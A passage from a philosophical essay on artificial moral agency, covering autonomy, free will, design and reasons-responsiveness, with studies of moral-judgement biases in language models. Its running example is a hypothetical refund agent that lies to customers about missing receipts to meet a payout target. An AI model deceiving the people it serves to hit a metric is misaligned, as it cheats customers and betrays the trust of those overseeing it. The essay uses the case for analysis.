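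Their better reply is that human beings are in the same position. If a neuroscientist could describe a clerk's brain completely, his learning might also turn out to be a fixed set of physical laws acting on a changing state. We would not conclude that he had stopped being a moral agent, so the engineer's description of the refund agent does not show that it lacks moral agency either. This seems correct to me, but the comparison also counts against the proposal. We would still treat the clerk as a moral agent because he still had reasons for what he did, whatever level we used to describe his brain.

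*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses levels of abstraction to argue against Floridi and Sanders. A program that resembles a human moral agent from the user's point of view may look different to its designer, and the designer remains responsible for it even if it can change its own programming. Floridi and Sanders can accept this, since two parties can be answerable for the same harm in different ways. But a company might want to call its software the accountable party, and most people would not realise that the word means much less here than in ordinary use, where someone who is accountable can be asked to explain themselves.

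### What "moral" means

The functional definition also changes the meaning of "moral." When Himma denies that a computer is a moral agent, he means that nobody could properly hold it to account for right and wrong. Floridi and Sanders say that a computer can be a moral agent, but they mean that it can be a source of good or evil. Both statements could be true of the refund agent, so the functional definition doesn't refute the traditional one.

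Floridi, who has since restated the view on his own, accepts that artificial agents are neither intelligent nor responsible, but he still regards them as accountable sources of moral action. He thinks his critics wrongly assume that all moral assessment is about responsibility. The example of the children is meant to show otherwise. Parents do tell a three-year-old that biting is wrong before she is responsible for it, but they explain this because they expect her to come to understand it, and nobody expects that of an email filter.

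Brey offers a way to keep most of what is useful in the proposal without the disputed word "agent". He calls any component of a network of people and things a "moral factor" if it has moral implications. The refund agent, its payout target and the form with the preset refusal are all moral factors in the customer's loss. We can study what each contributed, and change it, without deciding that any of them is a moral agent. Brey accepts that future robots may be able to deliberate about morality, but expects even these to lack important features of human agents.

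### Wallach and Allen's scale

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen also define moral agency functionally, but they consider what a system responds to. According to the magazine Yale Scientific, Wallach places all technology on a continuum with two dimensions. Autonomy is what the technology has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity is which inputs it can use in deciding what to do. A hammer has neither, while a thermostat has a little of both because it can sense temperature and turn on a furnace.

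The scale has three main regions. A system has operational morality if its designers have anticipated the situations it will meet and built in suitable responses, so the values remain the designers' own. A system has functional morality if it can itself assess some of the morally important features of a situation and respond to them. Full moral agency is what we ordinarily attribute to adults. The simple refund program would have operational morality if the shop had added a rule against refusing any claim with a valid receipt. The refund agent would have functional morality if it could recognise, without such a rule, that a refusal would cheat the customer, and this affected its decision.

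According to Yale Scientific, Wallach thought that the most advanced machines of the time had only operational morality. Current language models can discuss the ethics of an unfamiliar case at length. If that discussion influences what they do, functional morality is a more plausible description of them. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, doubts that machines will ever have full moral competence, but thinks that functionally moral systems may be feasible in limited areas of public morality, where moral sensitivity matters less. Refunds might be one such area, since the shop's policy settles most questions.

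The scale improves on the three criteria because autonomy alone does not move a system very far along it. An autopilot can fly an aircraft for hours while being sensitive to little beyond its instruments, whereas a program that advises a hospital ethics committee might take many values into account but be able only to give advice. It is not obvious which is closer to moral agency, and the scale provides no way to weigh its two dimensions against each other.

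"Sensitivity" is ambiguous, as "moral reason" was in the case of the dog that lies down beside a crying child. A thermostat in a hospital ward is sensitive to temperature, which matters morally because patients may die of cold, but it does not register the cold as bad for anyone. If ethical sensitivity requires registering something as bad for someone, a purely functional account must explain what that involves.

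Scheessele (2018), in *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines*, applies the scale to moral status. He argues that we have no moral obligations to a machine unless it has reached functional morality, and that some intelligent machines already have about as much moral status as plants and trees. But newborn babies are moral patients even though they can't make moral assessments, so it would take a further argument to show why a machine must be able to act morally before we can owe it anything.

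### Profiles of agency

Other philosophers have stopped asking whether a system is an agent and ask instead what kind of agent it is, and to what degree. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency along five dimensions:

- goal-directedness: seeking out certain states and maintaining them when something interferes;
- autonomy: starting to act without a prompt and, at higher levels, relying on what one has learned more than on what a designer built in;
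- efficacy: affecting the world without help from someone else;
- planning: making decisions that depend on each other over time, with a learned grasp of what is useful as a means;
- intentionality: acting for reasons.

Goal-directedness comes first because Dung holds that a system without goals is not an agent. At the lowest level, a system is goal-directed if describing it as having goals helps us predict or understand what it does. This is Dennett's view, and even bacteria qualify. At a higher level, the system must represent how valuable an outcome is separately from how its actions bring the outcome about. Psychologists test for this in animals by making a reward less attractive. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the food later makes it ill. If the rat presses less before tasting the food again, it was pressing to get the food, not merely from habit.

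The classical account thus becomes one of five dimensions, but Dung also makes it more demanding. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and then endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether a system could act for reasons in less sophisticated ways. The toddler who bit her brother to get his truck easily met Davidson's conditions but would probably not meet Dung's. Dung leaves consciousness out of all five dimensions, partly because it is so hard to investigate.

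Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade AI agents from 0 to 5 on each of autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Their aim is to help regulators match oversight to risk, so they do not require agents to have mental states like ours. They also leave out acting for reasons. Autonomy runs from complete dependence on a person's directions to acting with no oversight. Efficacy depends on both how much a system can change and where it acts, so a robot with limited powers in the physical world can score the same as a more powerful system that acts through people. Goal complexity rises from a single simple goal to inventing goals without limit, and generality from one task to the full range of human cognitive tasks.

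The table gives their scores for four older systems, followed by my own estimates for the refund agent.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Refund agent | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

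Under Dung's rule for comparing such profiles, one system has more agency than another, without qualification, only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If we apply this rule to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores, the driverless car has more agency than AlphaGo, but we can't rank it above or below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is more general.

The car also has more agency than the refund agent. This ranking is useful to a regulator, because a car can kill someone and a refund agent normally cannot. But if either can wrong a person by lying, it is the refund agent. The scores also wouldn't change if we replaced the refund agent with one that did the same work but never deceived a customer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions measure how much a system can do and how closely people need to watch it, and an honest agent may need as much watching as a dishonest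 one until we know which is which.

Dung explicitly sets moral agency aside, regarding it as a special form of agency that involves acting on moral reasons, which agency in general does not require. His profile can still rule out a system with no goals, which is not an agent and so cannot be a moral agent. But a low score on another dimension may not rule out moral agency. Dung notes that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have very little efficacy. They can still make a promise or tell a lie, so moral agency does not require much power to act on the world unaided.

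A high score doesn't guarantee moral agency either, even on the dimension that concerns reasons. A person can reflect on and endorse reasons of any kind. An embezzler may plan for years, ask himself whether the money is worth the risk, and decide that it is. He would score just as high if he had no idea why stealing was wrong.

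## Autonomy: working unsupervised, choosing, and having purposes of one's own

The embezzler decided for himself to go after the money, whereas the refund agent got its payout target from the shop. One might think that a system cannot be a moral agent if all its aims come from others, however cleverly it pursues them. People often say that such a system lacks autonomy, but they also call a car autonomous when its passenger chooses the destination. Hakli and Mäkelä point out in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016) that roboticists call a machine autonomous if it can perceive, learn and act without an outside operator. Philosophers use the word for self-government, which includes some control over one's own desires and values.

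Autonomy can mean running without supervision, choosing among options, reflecting on one's motives and endorsing them, or having purposes of one's own. A system may do some of these without the others.

### Four senses of "autonomy"

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, use "machine autonomy" to mean running without supervision. A driverless car has it, but a remote-controlled car does not, because someone has to steer it constantly. Floridi and Sanders use a weaker definition of autonomy, under which an internal timer is enough.

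The fixed-rule refund program has machine autonomy because it can pay small claims all weekend while the office is empty. It doesn't choose which claims to pay, at least not in any interesting sense. We can predict everything it will do from its rule, so we would learn nothing more by crediting it with preferences.

A dog seems to choose. If its owner calls while it is chasing a squirrel, it may turn back or keep running, and we explain its choice by what it wants more. But the dog presumably never considers whether it would be better off caring less about squirrels.

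In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other animals in having second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. His best-known example is a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. When he takes the drug, he acts against his second-order desire. Another addict might be glad of his addiction and take the drug willingly. On this hierarchical view, a person governs himself when the desire that moves him is one he wants to be moved by.

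Someone can pass Frankfurt's test with values that other people planted in her. Gudmunsen's *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023) retells an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works very hard and loves it. Her colleague Beth works less and has a more varied life. After failing to persuade Beth to change, the dean has rogue scientists rebuild her values to match Ann's. Beth is surprised by how hard she now works, but when she reflects on it she fully approves. Mele thinks Beth, unlike Ann, is not autonomous, because of how she acquired these values.

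Agents can develop these forms of autonomy in different orders. A dog has purposes of its own, such as getting food, although it never reflects on them. A clerk whose manager reads every letter before it goes out may have every form except freedom from supervision.

| | Runs unsupervised | Chooses | Reflects on its motives | Has purposes of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule program | Yes | No | No | No |
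| Dog | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Beth, after the scientists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not the ones they gave her |
| Closely supervised clerk | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The refund agent runs unsupervised. It is harder to say what belongs in its other three columns.

### List's conditions for free will

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats choosing as a question about free will. He holds that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

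- intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires;
- alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action it could take;
- causal control: its intentional states make the difference to what it does.

List takes these conditions from everyday practice. A judge distinguishes a planned crime from harm caused by a sleepwalker, without asking whether the criminal could have broken the laws of nature or designed his own character. Some philosophers would drop the second condition. Dennett pointed to Martin Luther, who reportedly told his accusers that he could do no other, yet we think he acted freely. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

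List uses Dennett's intentional stance to find out whether an AI system meets the conditions. Unlike an interpretivist, he treats a successful explanation from that stance only as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give her the ability. His argument about AI goes roughly as follows.

1. We have good reason to regard a system as an intentional agent if we can explain its behaviour clearly better that way than in any other.
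2. Such an explanation assumes that the system had several options, considered them in the light of its goals and picked one.
3. The system controls what it does if its goals and beliefs explain its actions better than the low-level states of its algorithm do.
4. An AI system of which all this is true has free will.

A thermostat and a simple chess computer fail, because a mechanical description explains them just as well. List leaves open whether any existing system passes.

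List argues that software can have alternative possibilities even if its present state determines what it does next, because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Suppose, for simplicity, that the refund agent's circuits can be in either of two states when it reads the kettle claim, one that always leads to payment and one that always leads to refusal. In both states, the agent believes that the claim is valid and wants to keep payouts low. Its circuit state allows only one outcome, but both are possible given only what it believes and wants. List thinks that this level of beliefs and wants is the one that matters for free will.

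The same reasoning would find alternative possibilities in a tossed coin, since tossing it is compatible with both heads and tails. List can reply that a coin is not an agent, but then his account relies mostly on his first condition. His second condition is also hard to reconcile with the third. If the agent believes and wants the same things in A and B, those attitudes cannot explain why it refused instead of paying. If its attitudes do determine what it does, its choice no longer seems open at the level where List needs it to be.

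List says that a free choice can be predictable. His example is that he dislikes alcohol, so his friends know what he will order at a restaurant, yet he still faces a choice when he gets there. This describes ordinary life convincingly. But the difference between levels of description does not seem to explain the sense in which he could have ordered wine, given his settled dislike of it.

Causal control is easier to apply. List requires that the agent would not act without a certain mental state, and that it would act in other similar circumstances if it had that state. For example, List's intention to vote "yes" makes the difference to whether his arm goes up, but the exact state of his neurons does not, because slightly different neural activity would also have raised it. This is stricter than Davidson's requirement that a reason cause the action. The climber's wish to be rid of the weight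 caused his hands to open, but on another day he might have had the same wish and kept his grip. The earlier test of the refund agent checks the first requirement, and varying the claims while keeping the target the same would check the second.

Another objection is that many AI systems do nothing until someone prompts them. Sven Nyholm concludes that such a machine collaborates with the people who start and supervise it rather than acting on its own. List compares a waiting system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats nobody had defined in advance. The refund agent is closer to the drone than to a chatbot, because a single instruction from the shop starts months of decisions.

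Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, goes further than List and argues that some agents built on language models already meet all three conditions. According to Neuroscience News, he examined Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. The Debrief quotes him as saying that we need to assume free will to understand and predict the latest agents. The fictional drone can illustrate the conditions but isn't evidence that existing machines meet them, so his argument about existing agents depends largely on Voyager. Martela describes agents like Voyager as setting their own goals, breaking them into plans and refining their tactics as they go. It is natural to explain that behaviour by intentions, but Semler and her critics disagree about whether intentions explain it better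 than training and instructions do.

Martela says these agents have "functional free will", which he distinguishes from physical free will. List would simply call it free will, because he thinks the label "functional" may make it sound like a lesser kind. In List's view, free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical version for it to fall short of.

List regards free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires a capacity for moral thought. Great apes probably have free will in his sense, but we don't hold them responsible for what they do. Aalto University, Martela's institution, evidently sees a similar gap, since the full headline of its *AI meets the conditions for having free will* adds that we need to give AI a moral compass.

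### Reflecting on one's motives

Formosa and colleagues require much more than List does. In their account, a fully autonomous agent must act on values that are genuinely its own and have certain skills and attitudes, such as the ability to criticise its values and enough self-respect to see itself as entitled to set its own ends. They divide this into three requirements. The agent must be able to generate its own goals and decide which matter most. It must have an adequate range of worthwhile options, unlike Joseph Raz's man in a pit, who can choose only whether to drink his drop of water now or later. And it must be able to examine and revise the values that guide its choices.

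They conclude that current AI systems meet none of these requirements and lack even basic agency, which they credit to bacteria. A bacterium keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive, whereas an AI system works towards objectives that its designers specified in advance and does not learn from what happens to it.

That description fits a chess program better than a recent language-model agent. The refund agent keeps notes and changes its practice after losing appeals. Nobody specified in advance that it should say receipts were missing, and the testers of Mythos 5 didn't specify its fake identities either. One can still object that the goals behind these steps came from other people, but that objection concerns the origin of the goals rather than rigidity.

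It is harder to say whether the refund agent could reflect on its motives. Suppose its chain of thought includes the sentence "I am giving the target too much weight." On Frankfurt's view, that sentence would matter only if it expressed a desire about one of the agent's own desires. If the agent then gave the target less weight in later claims, or asked the shop to remove the target, we would have some evidence that one of its motives was governing another. If the agent kept refusing claims as before, it might resemble the unwilling addict, or the sentence might just be the sort of thing people write in such situations.

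Formosa and colleagues think autonomy also depends on how an agent came to have its values, so even successful reflection would not be enough. They compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression. A woman may sincerely endorse a life of obedience because everyone around her has taught her since childhood that she deserves nothing else. Some philosophers think she is not fully autonomous, although she passes Frankfurt's test. Similarly, a model gets its "values" from data and feedback that other people selected, which often reflect those people's biases, and Formosa and colleagues say it cannot critically revise those values.

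The comparison may be apt, but it does not count strongly against moral agency. If the obedient woman lies to a neighbour to get money from him, she wrongs him, and most of us would hold her responsible for the lie even if we excused much else. Moral agency therefore cannot require full autonomy, or many people would lack it. Formosa and colleagues do not rule out a limited form of moral agency in future AI systems without consciousness.

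### Purposes of one's own

Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, agrees that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes. But he argues that the purposes of present AI agents come from outside them, whereas living things have purposes of their own. He thinks this remains true when an AI agent starts to pursue goals that conflict with what people want. When the shop's agent deceived customers, the deception served the target. The shop did not want this, but that does not show that the deception served a purpose of the agent's own.

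Shea bases this contrast on how purposes arise, not on what a system is made of, in reply to the common charge that it favours biology for no good reason. In nature, purposes arise together with goal-directed behaviour in a way that he finds absent from current AI systems. He sees tiny hints that AI could develop in the same direction, and suggests that we could decide against this and keep AI systems as increasingly powerful tools.

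*A Matter of Time* (2026) gives a related account, drawing on theoretical biology. An organism's parts help maintain the conditions they need to keep working. The heart, for instance, pumps the blood that keeps it alive. The organism's own organisation therefore makes some things go well or badly for it, whereas an observer or a designer assigns a machine its apparent goal. People also repair ordinary machines and interpret their results. If the refund agent misses its target, the shop loses money, but nothing need go wrong for the agent. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, likewise treats advanced AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from outside, through design.

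Having purposes in this biological sense is clearly not enough for moral agency, since bacteria have them. Whether a moral agent needs them is less clear. Every human wrongdoer is alive and so has them, which leaves us with no human example of a wrongdoer without them. But suppose an artificial agent understands why fraud is wrong, could refrain from it, and defrauds a customer anyway to meet a target in which it has no stake. Its lack of a stake is a good reason to doubt that we could harm it by taking the target away, but not obviously a reason to doubt that it wronged the customer.

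"One's own" also means different things in these debates. Beth is a living organism, so she presumably has purposes of her own in Shea's sense both before and after the scientists visit her. Mele objects that she did not acquire her new values in the right way. A bacterium has no values, so this objection could not apply to it.

An agent also needs some way of trading its goals off against one another fairly consistently, as Shea argues in *Representation and Agency*. He refrains from gorging himself at a buffet, for example, because his friends would think less of him. Someone who put food first at one moment and reputation first at the next would keep undermining his own goals. The refund agent would do the same if it cheated one customer out of the price of a kettle to protect the target, then paid a much larger invalid claim to seem generous. It would be hard to say what such an agent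 was trying to do overall. Engineers could correct the inconsistency, but the agent would still be pursuing borrowed purposes, only more coherently.

### The design objection

Many arguments that robots cannot be responsible claim that responsibility requires a capacity robots lack, such as emotion or self-reflection. Hakli and Mäkelä observe that roboticists can always answer by promising to build that capacity into the next generation of robots. They therefore grant, for the sake of argument, that a robot has every capacity a moral agent could need, including consciousness.

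1. A responsible agent must be autonomous.
2. Whether an agent is autonomous depends partly on how it acquired its values and capacities.
3. Engineers gave the robot its values and capacities, which is too much like manipulation.
4. The robot is therefore not autonomous, and so not responsible.

Beth's case supports the idea that history matters, but it is an imperfect model for a robot's, because the scientists overrode values she already had and a new robot has none to override. Two other cases are more like a robot's, because in them somebody intervenes before the person has any values.

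In one of these, also by Mele, Diana knows the complete state and laws of a deterministic universe. She assembles a fertilised egg so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will deliberate rationally thirty years later and do exactly what she wants. In the other, by Derk Pereboom, neuroscientists program a man named Plum at the beginning of his life so that he often reasons selfishly. As an adult, Plum thinks it over and kills White. He feels no irresistible urge to do so, and he can generally regulate his actions by moral reasons. Pereboom concludes that Plum is not responsible, and that it cannot matter whether the programming happened seconds or forty years before the killing.

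Compatibilists think that we can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything we do, and some deny that design removes responsibility. Gudmunsen quotes Gary Watson, who could not see why being determined by another person should undermine freedom if being determined by the natural world does not. Frankfurt thought that a manipulator could create a morally free agent, because what matters is what we are, not how we came to be that way. Powers's comparison with a child's upbringing makes this easier to accept, since many parents deliberately try to make their child honest. If their daughter later returns a lost wallet, her wish to return it is still her own.

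Pereboom draws the opposite lesson. His series of cases ends with an ordinary man in a deterministic world, and he argues that if Plum is not responsible, neither is this man. So anyone who wants to excuse robots because of their design, without excusing everybody, must find a relevant difference between programming and upbringing.

People's ability to outgrow their upbringing can't be the difference Hakli and Mäkelä need between people and robots, because they already grant, for their argument, that the robot can criticise its own values. They imagine a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary, but later grows uncomfortable with the killing, goes through a crisis and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we could even imagine this story about a robot. If the refund agent could come to reject its target as the son rejected war, and kept it instead,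 it would matter much less that the shop had supplied the target.

Gudmunsen defines design as intentionally making or modifying something so that it has a function. He argues that design removes autonomy only when the designer's actions are the causal source of what the agent does. A designed agent could still be autonomous if the source is instead an impersonal process such as evolution. He therefore recommends evolving artificial moral agents in artificial environments rather than programming them.

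It is unclear how this test applies to a language model. Engineers choose the training goal but not the billions of numbers that result, and people wrote most of the text the model learns from without having such a system in mind. Dog breeders similarly choose the traits they want but not the genes. Gudmunsen thinks that breeders did design dogs, though he calls this a borderline case, so he would probably say the same about language models. Yet a sheepdog still wants food for itself, whatever its breeders wanted it to do. An agent can therefore be designed and still have some purposes of its own, even if its design explains most of what it does.

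Design may also be objectionable because it is manipulative. Gudmunsen discusses Bartek Chomanski's argument that makers manipulate artificial servants by programming them to find their deepest fulfilment in meeting human needs, which leaves them only one realistic choice of life. This would wrong the servants if they were moral patients, but a servant who lied to a visitor could still have done something wrong.

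These positions have very different implications for a company that wants to build a responsible agent. If Frankfurt is right, its engineers could program the agent's values directly, as long as the agent could reflect on those values and identify with them. If Gudmunsen is right, the engineers would have to let the values emerge from a process they did not control, which is a lot to ask of a business that needs the agent for a routine job such as handling refunds. If Pereboom is right, no way of building the agent would make it responsible, but humans are not responsible either, however they are raised.

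### Whether "its own reasons" already requires autonomy

The classical account requires that an agent's *own* reasons cause its action. Davidson's two conditions make this a weak requirement, though a defender of the account might say it provides all the autonomy we need. Plum meets the conditions when he kills White, as does Beth when she stays late at work. So does the unwilling addict, who takes the drug because he wants it, even though he hates wanting it.

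List's account fits within this framework. His intentional agency is what the classical account already describes, and his causal control is a stricter version of Davidson's second condition. If he is right that explaining an action by intentions assumes that the agent had alternatives, then choosing adds little to the classical account. Freedom from supervision adds nothing to it, because even the closely watched clerk acts for his own reasons.

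"Own" can also be read in a stronger sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe and the early Davidson both held that we can set out an agent's reason as practical reasoning that starts from the agent's goal. One may then ask what makes a goal the agent's and not merely a state of some part of the agent. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* raises this question about the causal theory of action. If a mental state inside me causes my arm to move, why does that count as *my* moving it? The paper proposes that the parts of a self-moving agent get their functions from the ends of the whole, so a desire's function is to contribute to what the whole agent is pursuing.

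If this is correct, the classical account tacitly requires an agent with ends of its own, and the refund agent might not perform actions at all. Shea's contrast between imposed purposes and purposes of one's own would then be part of the theory of action, not an extra condition for moral agency. But the proposal leaves open where those ends must come from. A night watchman may guard a warehouse only because his employer told him to, and guarding it is still what he, as a whole, is doing. One could reply that he took the job for ends of his own, such as feeding his family. This reply counts against the refund agent only if every aim an agent takes from someone else must rest on an aim of its own, and neither of Davidson's conditions implies that.

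No reasonable reading of "own reasons" requires endorsement. Suppose the unwilling addict steals from his sister to buy the drug. He disowns the desire that moves him, yet he steals intentionally and for a reason, and his sister has every right to complain. His lack of a second-order desire to steal does not excuse him, though he might be excused if, when he opened her purse, the fact that the money was hers could not have stopped him.

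## Responsiveness to reasons

The addict who stole from his sister may still have had some control over himself. For example, he might have closed the purse if he had learned the money was for her rent.

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed this idea into a theory of responsibility in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Davidson's two conditions concern what caused an act on one occasion. Fischer and Ravizza also ask what the same process would have led to if there had been good reason to do something else.

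### Guidance control

In one thought experiment, a scientist secretly puts a device in a voter's brain that will change the voter's mind if he starts to lean towards the candidate the scientist dislikes. The voter weighs the candidates and votes the way the scientist wants on his own, so the device does nothing. He could not have voted for anyone else, but most people would still hold him responsible for his vote.

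Frankfurt introduced cases of this kind in 1969, and Fischer and Ravizza used them to separate two kinds of control. The voter lacks regulative control because he could not have brought about a different result. But he has guidance control because his own thinking produced the vote and is sensitive to reasons.

We test for guidance control by holding fixed the mechanism that actually produced the act and imagining a sufficient reason to act differently. A mechanism is a kind of process, such as ordinary deliberation, hypnosis or an irresistible urge. The device never switched on, so it is not part of the mechanism behind the vote. We ask only how the voter's deliberation would have gone if he had learned, for example, that his candidate took bribes.

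Fischer and Ravizza divided responsiveness into receptivity, which is recognising reasons, and reactivity, which is acting on the reasons one recognises. They described three levels:

- strong: whenever there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise it and act on it;
- weak: there is at least one possible situation in which the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it;
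- moderate: the agent recognises reasons, including some moral ones, in a regular pattern that other people can understand, and would act on at least one sufficient reason to do otherwise.

Strong responsiveness is too much to require, since anyone who knowingly does wrong lacks it. Weak responsiveness is too little, because a claims clerk would have it even if he saw a reason to pay a valid claim for exactly £1,000 but no reason to pay one for £999 or £2,000, and we would wonder whether he understood what the payments were for. Fischer and Ravizza therefore proposed moderate responsiveness as the condition, which requires much more receptivity than reactivity. This lets us blame people who see clearly what they ought to do and don't do it.

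They defended the low standard for reactivity by arguing that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. Mele objected with the case of a man so afraid of going outdoors that he will miss his daughter's wedding next door, although he would leave the house if it caught fire. He can react to the fire, but it is far from clear that he could have reacted to the wedding. Similarly, an AI agent might be able to pay a valid claim only when the customer threatens to sue.

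Guidance control also requires that the mechanism be the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza thought people make it their own by taking responsibility for it, usually as they grow up. They come to see that their choices affect the world, accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for what they do, and base both beliefs on evidence. This is meant to handle cases like Beth's, since she took responsibility for her old way of making decisions, not for the one the scientists gave her. A language model can easily write that it accepts responsibility, but its developers could also have trained it to write the opposite. Whether it has taken responsibility would therefore have to depend mostly on whether it bases these beliefs on evidence.

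The theory helps explain the case of the climber whose hands loosened on the rope. A fit of nerves opened them, and would have done so even if he had had a far better reason to hold on, such as the other man being his son. The mechanism was not responsive to reasons, so he lacked guidance control. This explanation is more informative than saying that his desire didn't cause his hands to open "in the right way".

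### A test with paired claims

The earlier test on the kettle claim moved the receipt and removed the payout target to find out what had caused one refusal. To measure responsiveness, the shop's engineers need to test many claims and change a fact that affects what the shop owes.

Suppose they collect 100 claims for goods that arrived damaged. They write a second version of each in which the customer admits that she dropped the item, and change nothing else. The shop owes a refund on the first version but not on the second. They also write a third version that only rewords the first, for example with "I'd like my money back" in place of "Please refund me". The table shows how five invented agents might decide.

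| Agent | Pays only if the item arrived damaged | Pays only if the customer dropped it | Decision changes with the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 92 | 1 | 3 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Seldom moved | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Easily swayed | 70 | 4 | 35 |

Adding the first two columns gives the number of pairs in which the decision changed with the facts. That number can mislead, because the coin-tossing agent changes its decision in 50 pairs without responding to anything. Subtracting the second column from the first gives how many more damaged items than dropped items each agent pays for, which is 91 for the careful agent, 0 for the coin-tosser and 66 for the easily swayed one.

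The easily swayed agent usually responds to who broke the kettle, but the wording column shows that it changes more than a third of its decisions when a customer phrases the same request differently. The agent that refuses everything has a perfect score in that column because it refuses regardless of the wording or the facts.

For the agent that is seldom moved, we need to look at which 12 pairs moved it. If they involve the 12 most expensive items, the agent may be treating small losses as unimportant, which is callous but intelligible. If nothing connects them, the agent resembles the clerk who recognises only a loss of £1,000. With only 100 pairs, a count of 12 fits any true rate from about 7% to 20%.

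The engineers could separate receptivity from reactivity by also asking the agent in each case whether the shop owes the customer a refund. Suppose it answers correctly for 95 pairs but still changes its decision in only 12. If its answers reflect what it recognises when it decides, it is highly receptive but only slightly reactive. Fischer and Ravizza thought that combination enough for responsibility, provided the mechanism was the agent's own. If the agent instead answers correctly for only 12 pairs, it mostly can't tell valid claims from invalid ones, and we would have much less reason to blame it.

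### Changing the question but not the facts

Most published experiments of this kind on language models correspond to the wording column. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared moral advice from four models with people's judgements. 404 Media gives an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. The models tended to answer "no" both when asked whether you leave the meeting to help and when asked whether you stay in the meeting rather than help.

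*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that researchers first gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems of cooperation to the models and to 285 people in the United States. In the dilemmas, the models were more biased towards inaction than people were, and they were also biased towards answering "no". A second experiment, with 474 new participants, used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. Both biases persisted in the models, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. The same thing happened with everyday quarrels from an internet forum.

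The last experiment compared versions of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta. The version Meta had tuned to work as a chatbot showed both tendencies, while the untuned version and one that other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments showed neither. Training a model to be a well-behaved assistant may therefore make its moral judgements less consistent.

The preference for "no" is better evidence of unresponsiveness than the preference for inaction. Nobody thinks the word "no" is a reason to leave a roommate in trouble. But many people think it is worse to cause a harm than to allow one, so a question that turns an action into an omission may also change the relevant reasons.

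The same difficulty affects a larger test in *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), which contains 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car and it is suffering. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely will do so only if you ask. In the second, the friend is about to kill it and will go ahead unless you object. A model whose answers consistently favor ending the deer's suffering should say "yes" to asking the friend and "no" to stopping him, and one whose answers consistently favor keeping the deer alive should say the opposite. Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias and two "yes" answers as action bias.

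The table gives the results for six models as percentages, with a coin toss for comparison.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 17.9 | 0.5 | 81.7 |
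| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 11.9 | 14.7 | 73.4 |
| Coin toss | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The smaller Gemma model was less consistent than random guessing because it answered "no" so often. In all three model families where Lee and colleagues compared two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias of the first eight models tested, but it intervened in both versions more often than any of the others.

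These figures probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary cases. Lee and colleagues started with ambiguous dilemmas and kept those on which a language model gave conflicting verdicts when playing different kinds of moral philosopher, such as a utilitarian and a Kantian. Across the eight models, omission bias averaged about 30% on these dilemmas and 17% on a random sample of the original ones. Answering "no" twice is also not always a mistake. Someone might think that the friend who knows about such things should decide what happens to the deer, and so neither ask him to kill it nor stop him.

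### What moves the answer

A model's preference for "no" could come from a bias towards the word itself, towards whichever option comes second, or against approving of things. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these biases with twenty dilemmas and 1.35 million trials on ten models, some with several levels of reasoning. He asked whether the model approved of a course of action or opposed it, varied the order of "yes" and "no", and in other trials replaced the two words with neutral labels such as A and B.

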